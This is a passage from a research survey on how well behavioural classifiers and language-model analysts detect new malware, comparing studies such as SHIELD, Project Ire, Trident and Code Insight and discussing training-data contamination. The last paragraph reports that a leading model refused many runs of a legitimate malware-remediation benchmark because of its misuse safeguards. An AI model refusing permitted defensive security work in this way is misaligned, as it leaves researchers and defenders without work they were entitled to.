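where α sets how much consistency counts. The pairs came from the two sandboxes for one model and from different customers' machines for the other.

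| Recall on customers' machines | Trained in Tencent sandbox | Trained on customers' traces |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 16.7% | 49.5% |
| With adjusted family mix or graded labels | 20.0% | 50.6% |
| With consistency between traces as well | 21.6% | 51.8% |

Kaya and colleagues also let the sandbox model reject unfamiliar traces instead of classifying them. At a setting that rejected 10% of sandbox traces, it rejected 53% of the malware and 39% of the benign programs from customers' machines. It still detected only 23.5% of the malware it classified.

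Training on customers' traces helps more than any of these remedies, and 52% may not be the limit. Kaya and colleagues had only about 500 malicious programs from customers' machines for training, compared with 46,400 from the Tencent sandbox. In a separate experiment, recall was 35% with a quarter of the customer data, 41% with half and 46% with all of it. Recall was still rising, and an antivirus company has far more data than they did, though they doubt that more data would close the gap. However, their models use the complete trace, so they can classify a program only after it has ended, when ransomware may have finished its work. A detector that had to decide earlier would have less information.

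A recall of 50% at this last stage can still be useful. If the static layers stop 95% of malware and the behavioural model catches half of the rest, the whole product stops 97.5%. Behaviour monitoring had a similar role in AV-Comparatives' 2012 test.

### Later malware and new families

The customer traces covered only six months, too short a period to show how behavioural models age. Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory offers a public dataset of program behaviour whose training files date from 2017 to 2023, while malware from 2024 appears only in the test set. The laboratory's first models were 95.4% accurate on the test set. It notes that performance deteriorates on newer samples but gives no separate figure for them. Direct comparisons with static models are also scarce. *EXE-Bench* (2026), a benchmark that ranks Windows detectors on stability over time as well as accuracy, does not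 yet include dynamic ones.

Dambra and colleagues compared the two approaches, and their results give some support to the claim that behaviour carries over to new families better than file contents do. Static features worked better than dynamic ones on families in the training data, and combining them brought only a marginal improvement. On new families, the dynamic model's recall was about eight percentage points higher than the static model's. But that test included no unfamiliar benign programs, so the dynamic model may simply have flagged more programs of every kind.

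Two studies of unseen ransomware had very different results. *Cost-Aware Hierarchical Multi-Agent Ransomware Detection and Family Attribution* tested a system that combines static, dynamic and memory analysis. Its recall was 88.3% on a random split but averaged 44% on 16 families left out of training, ranging from 28% for WannaCry to 64% for Qilin. The F1 scores for these families all imply 100% precision, which a test without benign files would produce, so the test does not measure false alarms.

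This is poor evidence against behavioural detection, because the system may never have run some of the ransomware it missed. It starts with static analysis and clears a file without running it if the static score is low enough.

In *SHIELD*, Raz, Putrevu and colleagues (2025) looked only at disk activity. Their detector monitors the disk from outside the operating system and measures, for example, how many files a program touches, how many bytes it changes and how random the data become. It doesn't use file names, so it cannot memorise them. When it judged 100 disk actions at a time, its accuracy was 97.3% on known ransomware and benign programs, and averaged 94.6% on ten families absent from training. For those ten families, the average fell to 76.4% when it judged only two actions at a time.

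Raz and colleagues also let the detector stop the disk while the ransomware was running. It stopped all ten families after they had damaged an average of 32 files (0.14% of those on the disk) with the shortest stretches and 114 (0.52%) with the longest. The false positive rate was at most 3.6% on benign applications that were not in the training data, which makes the result more convincing than high recall alone would.

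Because ten families is a small sample, stopping all of them is still compatible with a true rate as low as 69%. Ransomware is also the easiest case for detection by behaviour, because the harm it does is to encrypt many files, which is plainly visible on the disk. A program that steals a few passwords would leave much less for this detector to measure.

### Why the Oak Ridge sandbox product did better

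The sandbox product at Oak Ridge caught 55% and 59% of the new executables, more than three times the recall of Kaya and colleagues' sandbox-trained models on customers' machines. The main difference is that the product ran every file in its vendor's own sandbox. The vendor probably trained the model on traces from that sandbox too, so the model was tested on the same kind of traces it had learned from. If so, the closest comparison is the Tencent model, which caught 63% of the malware in the harder mix of families when tested in its own sandbox. The similarity may be partly a coincidence, because the malware was different.

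Running a file in a sandbox takes time. Kaya and colleagues consider the delay unacceptable for a program that a user wants to open immediately, so their detector has to work with traces from the user's own machine. A product that inspects files on the network must either delay a file or risk reaching a verdict after someone has opened it. In the Bad Rabbit case, the sandbox verdict came too late to protect the first customer, though it did protect the tenth.

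A sandbox product also has the file, so its model can use static features alongside the trace, as Microsoft's second model for Bad Rabbit did. Bridges and colleagues measured the product as a whole, so their figures do not show how much of its recall came from behaviour.

### New programs with old behaviour

Using run-time data does not show that a detector recognises new behaviour. A model can memorise the name of an infected browser as easily as a sequence of bytes, and it will then fail on a machine without that browser. Where behavioural models did well on new families, as in *SHIELD*, the training data already contained ransomware that encrypted files, so the behaviour was not new. None of these studies removed a whole type of malicious action from the training data and then tested whether the model could detect it.

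The nearest evidence comes from familiar malware that behaved in unfamiliar ways. On customers' machines, Kaya and colleagues' sandbox-trained model gave Emotet an average score of about 90% when the traces were fairly close to the sandbox traces (a distance of 0.60), but about 60% when they were further away (0.75). The model trained on customers' traces gave WannaCry an average score of 97% when a trace contained at least one of its published telltale signs and 52% when it contained none. Benign programs averaged only 13%, so the model had learned more about WannaCry than those signs.

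## Language models that analyse programs

A trained classifier turns a file or a trace into numbers and returns a score, while a language model used as a malware analyst reads text. This text might be a sandbox report or the output of a decompiler, which translates machine code into something close to the C programming language. The model then describes what the program does and gives a verdict. It needs no collection of labelled malware, because its training text covered programming and computer security. This broad training might help with new malware, since the purpose of code that steals passwords can still be clear from reading it, even if the method is unfamiliar. But the same training also makes it much harder to establish that a file is new to the model.

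### Project Ire

Microsoft announced a system of this kind, Project Ire, in August 2025. According to Microsoft's *Project Ire autonomously identifies malware at scale*, the system receives a file with no information about its origin or purpose. Automated tools identify the file type and map the paths that execution can take through the program. The language model then examines the program function by function, calls decompilers, sandboxes and other tools as needed, and adds each finding to a log called the chain of evidence. A validator can check the claims in the final report against this log, using statements from Microsoft's malware experts.

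Microsoft tested the system on two collections of files. The first contained Windows drivers, the programs that let Windows communicate with hardware. The malicious drivers came from a public database of drivers that attackers have used, and the benign ones came from Windows Update. The second collection contained "hard-target" files that none of Microsoft's other automated systems could classify and that were due for manual review.

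| | Windows drivers | Hard files |
|---|---|---|
| Number of files | Not given | Nearly 4,000 |
| Precision | 98% | 89% |
| Recall | 83% | 26% |
| False positive rate | 2% | 4% |

The formula for precision implies that about 55% of the hard files were malicious. The system therefore caught roughly 570 of 2,200 malicious files, missed about 1,600, and wrongly flagged about 70 of 1,800 benign ones. It was more than six times as likely to flag a malicious file as a benign one, so it did much more than flag files for being unfamiliar.

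The fall in recall from 83% to 26% suggests that the system has trouble with the same files as other detectors. It does not show how much of the trouble comes from the files being new, because the hard files differed in other ways too. They were newer than the model's training text, but they were also of a different kind, and existing detectors had already removed the easy cases, as with the missed files in EMBER2024. The 26% is therefore a useful measure of what the system could add to an existing product, but a poor estimate of its recall on new malware in general.

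Microsoft does not appear to have published better figures since. In August 2026, the *Project Ire* project page still gave only the driver results and described the system's release within Defender as still to come.

### Verdicts and false alarms in later tests

In *Trident*, Gemini 3 Pro read the sandbox reports of 500 malicious and 500 benign Windows programs. It caught 96.2% of the malware but wrongly flagged 8.8% of the benign programs, far too many for a product.

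A weakness of this approach is that a language model has to estimate how common a behaviour is among benign programs, whereas a trained classifier learns this from its benign training files. In one false alarm, the model considered a program malicious partly because it changed the computer's internet proxy settings. The researchers had the model turn this suspicion into a rule and ran the rule on 7,006 benign programs, 158 of which also changed these settings.

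The researchers therefore used the model mainly to write rules. It produced 13,998 rules from known malware. A filter removed every rule that matched a benign program, along with some others, leaving 8,648. The model classified files directly only when they matched just a few groups of similar rules. This cut the false positive rate to 0.24%, with a recall of 93.6%.

Choi (2026), in *MARS*, tested six language models on 1,195 Windows and Linux programs in July and August 2026. For each file, every model received the same summary of its structure, the functions it imports and the text inside it. On Windows files, recall ranged from 76.7% to 99.3% and the false positive rate from 0.3% to 18.5%. On Linux files, recall ranged from 59.4% to 95.0% and the false positive rate was at most 3.3%. When Gemini 2.5 Flash judged the same 30 Windows files ten times, it flagged nine of them in some runs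 but not in others.

The collection was also easy to classify. A small classifier trained on only five features, such as file size and whether the program was 32-bit or 64-bit, had a balanced accuracy of 93.6% on the Windows files. The language models averaged 92.4%, though they had not trained on this collection. On the 300 files where the small classifier was least certain, it was right 71% of the time and the language models were right 84% to 94% of the time. The language models evidently used more than the five features, but the extra information could include product and publisher names, which Choi left in the summaries.

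Neither study compared language models with antivirus products. VirusTotal did so for Code Insight, its analysis system based on Google's Gemini models. *Reversing at Scale* (Quintero, Bennett and Tarter, 2025) describes a test on all 9,981 Apple programs that VirusTotal received for the first time on 18 October 2025. Code Insight worked from a condensed version of each program's code, without metadata or antivirus results. It flagged 164 programs, while at least one of more than 70 antivirus engines flagged 67 programs.

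A manual review supported Code Insight on 33 of those 67. Thirty were false alarms by Microsoft's engine, which Microsoft confirmed and corrected, and ClamAV had flagged the other three for how they were signed rather than for harmful behaviour. Code Insight also found malware that every engine had missed. One program downloaded and ran further code and sent data from the computer to the malware's operators. No engine flagged it on the first day, but eleven did by 28 October.

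Recall can't be calculated from these results, because nobody determined how many of the 9,981 programs were malicious. But even if all 164 alerts had been wrong, the false positive rate would have been about 1.6%, well below the 8.8% in *Trident*. Many of the programs that only Code Insight flagged were adware, licence-key generators or game cheats, and whether these count as false alarms depends on the definition of malware.

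### What the model may already have read

In eleven of twelve months, the rules in *Trident* missed less malware from new families than a static classifier did. But the files date from 2019 and 2020, and the training text of Gemini 3, which wrote the rules, runs to January 2025. That text may describe the new families, even though the files used to write the rules included none of them.

People outside the company that built a language model usually don't have a full list of its training text, which may include published malware analyses, leaked source code and lists of file hashes. If the training text includes a report on a program, a distinctive piece of text in that program could be enough for the model to recall the report. A model that can search the web or look up a file's hash on VirusTotal during the analysis can also find other people's verdicts, even on malware that appeared after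 its training ended.

*Multi-View Decompilation for LLM-Based Malware Classification*, by Efe and Raina (2026), tested five smaller language models on 100 decompiled programs. Claude Haiku 4.5 had the highest F1 score, 92.5%. All but one of the 50 malicious programs came from a public repository of well-known malware, and 26 belonged to two famous families, Mirai and MyDoom. The benign programs were original. A model that recognised famous malware and labelled everything else harmless would have done very well on this test.

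*The Next Challenge for Agentic Cybersecurity* (Spence, Assaderaghi and colleagues, 2026) gives an idea of how much familiarity can help. Experts spent more than 5,000 hours writing 19 programs for it that have never been public. In one task, a model had to work out how a compression program stores data. When the program was a version of the public tool gzip with about 200 changed lines, GPT-5.6 Sol solved all eight variants, and each cost about $2 and took about ten minutes. When it was a large private program, the model solved seven of eight, and each cost about $31 and took about an hour and a half. Familiarity may not explain the whole difference, because the two programs also differed in design, and a private program of only 1,100 lines was as easy as the gzip version.

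*Trident* used malware first seen in 2026 to check whether the rules depended on the model having read about the malware. A newer Gemini model with the same training cutoff wrote rules from 4,307 of these files, and the rules caught 93.9% of another 589. Recall on the older files had been 94.2%, so the rules evidently did not depend on such knowledge. But both groups of new files came from the same 520 families, so many test files probably had relatives among the files used to write the rules. *Trident* also had no new benign programs and filtered the rules with the old ones. A rule that matched something common to all recent programs, harmless or not, could have passed that filter and raised the measured recall.

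### Which tests were clean

A clean test needs files that first appeared after the model's training cutoff, no lookups during the analysis, and benign programs that the model is unlikely to recognise by name. Even then, a new file can be a variant of an old family whose source code is in the training text, so a test of new families would also have to exclude such variants.

| Test | Files newer than the training text | No lookups | Unfamiliar benign programs |
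|---|---|---|---|
| Project Ire, drivers | Not ensured | Yes, by Microsoft's account | No |
| Project Ire, hard files | Yes | Yes, by Microsoft's account | Yes |
| Code Insight, Apple programs | Probably | Yes | Probably, but mostly unlabelled |
| *Trident*, malware from 2026 | Yes | Yes | No |
| Choi | Not ensured | Yes | Few |
| Efe and Raina | No | Yes | Yes |

Only Project Ire's test on hard files appears to meet all three conditions, but Microsoft chose these files because other systems had failed on them. Microsoft also doesn't name the language model or say how it determined which files were malicious. No published test meets the conditions with an ordinary mix of new malware, which is needed to estimate what share of unseen malware these systems detect.

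### Correct verdicts and correct explanations

A model can reach the right verdict but misdescribe some of the code, or the reverse. Project Ire correctly flagged a program that shuts down antivirus software, but misread one of its functions as a defence against analysis, a claim the validator marked as unsupported. Code Insight correctly reported that a component of Hopper, a legitimate tool for analysing programs, keeps a connection open and accepts commands, but wrongly concluded that the component was malware.

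Zheng, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *Is "Knowing It's Malicious" Enough?*, scored verdicts and explanations separately. They gave seven language models summaries of the code of 230 malicious and 25 benign Android apps. For the malicious apps, they compared the models' explanations with 62 reports by security companies. They broke each explanation into statements with an action, the thing affected and a target, for example "steal, text messages, attacker's server". If a, b and c are 1 for a match on each part and 0 otherwise, then

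score = 0.6a + 0.3b + 0.1c

and a statement counted as correct if it scored at least 0.8. It therefore had to get both the action and the thing affected right, while the target made no difference.

| Measure | Range across the seven models |
|---|---|
| Malicious apps correctly called malicious | 78–98% |
| Benign apps correctly cleared | 36–88% |
| F1 for individual statements | 7–30% |
| F1 for general types of behaviour | 36–67% |
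| F1 for the category of malware | 8–33% |

Gemini 2.5 Pro called 98% of the malware malicious, but it also called about half of the benign apps malicious, and its F1 score for individual statements was only 24%. A model's verdict alone is therefore little evidence of whether it has understood a program. When the researchers added details such as the app's name and signing information, Gemini cleared 83% of the benign apps instead of 48%. Across the models, these details did not consistently improve the individual statements, so better verdicts did not require a better understanding of the code.

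The low scores for statements probably understate the quality of the explanations. Most reports described a whole malware family rather than the particular app, so a model could lose points for a correct observation that the report left out. Other language models judged that the cited code supported the statement in 58% to 92% of cases. The seven models are also much less capable than those of late 2026.

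The same research group has since built an analysis system in which a second model reviews each finding and sends back those without enough support. Qian, Zheng and colleagues (2026) argue in *Malaika* that this is needed because language models commonly turn partial evidence into overconfident claims. In the earlier study's manual check of 350 explanations, however, unsupported claims made up only 2.6% of the errors, while missing the decisive evidence accounted for 34.5% and choosing the wrong malware category for 35.6%. The check covered only malicious apps, so it could not show how often overconfident claims lead to false alarms on benign ones.

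Understanding can also be scored by having the model act on it. Four of the private programs by Spence and colleagues imitate malware, and the model has to undo their effects without damaging the user's data. GPT-6 Astra averaged 5.72 out of six points, GPT-5.6 Sol averaged 2.06 and Claude Fable 5.1 averaged 0.19. When it does not refuse the task, the best current model can therefore work out in detail what unfamiliar malware does. However, 81 of GPT-6 Astra's 262 runs across all the programs produced no gradable result, mostly because its safeguards against misuse led it to refuse. Spence and colleagues also tell the model that the program is malware, so the test does not measure whether the model would have recognised it as malware.
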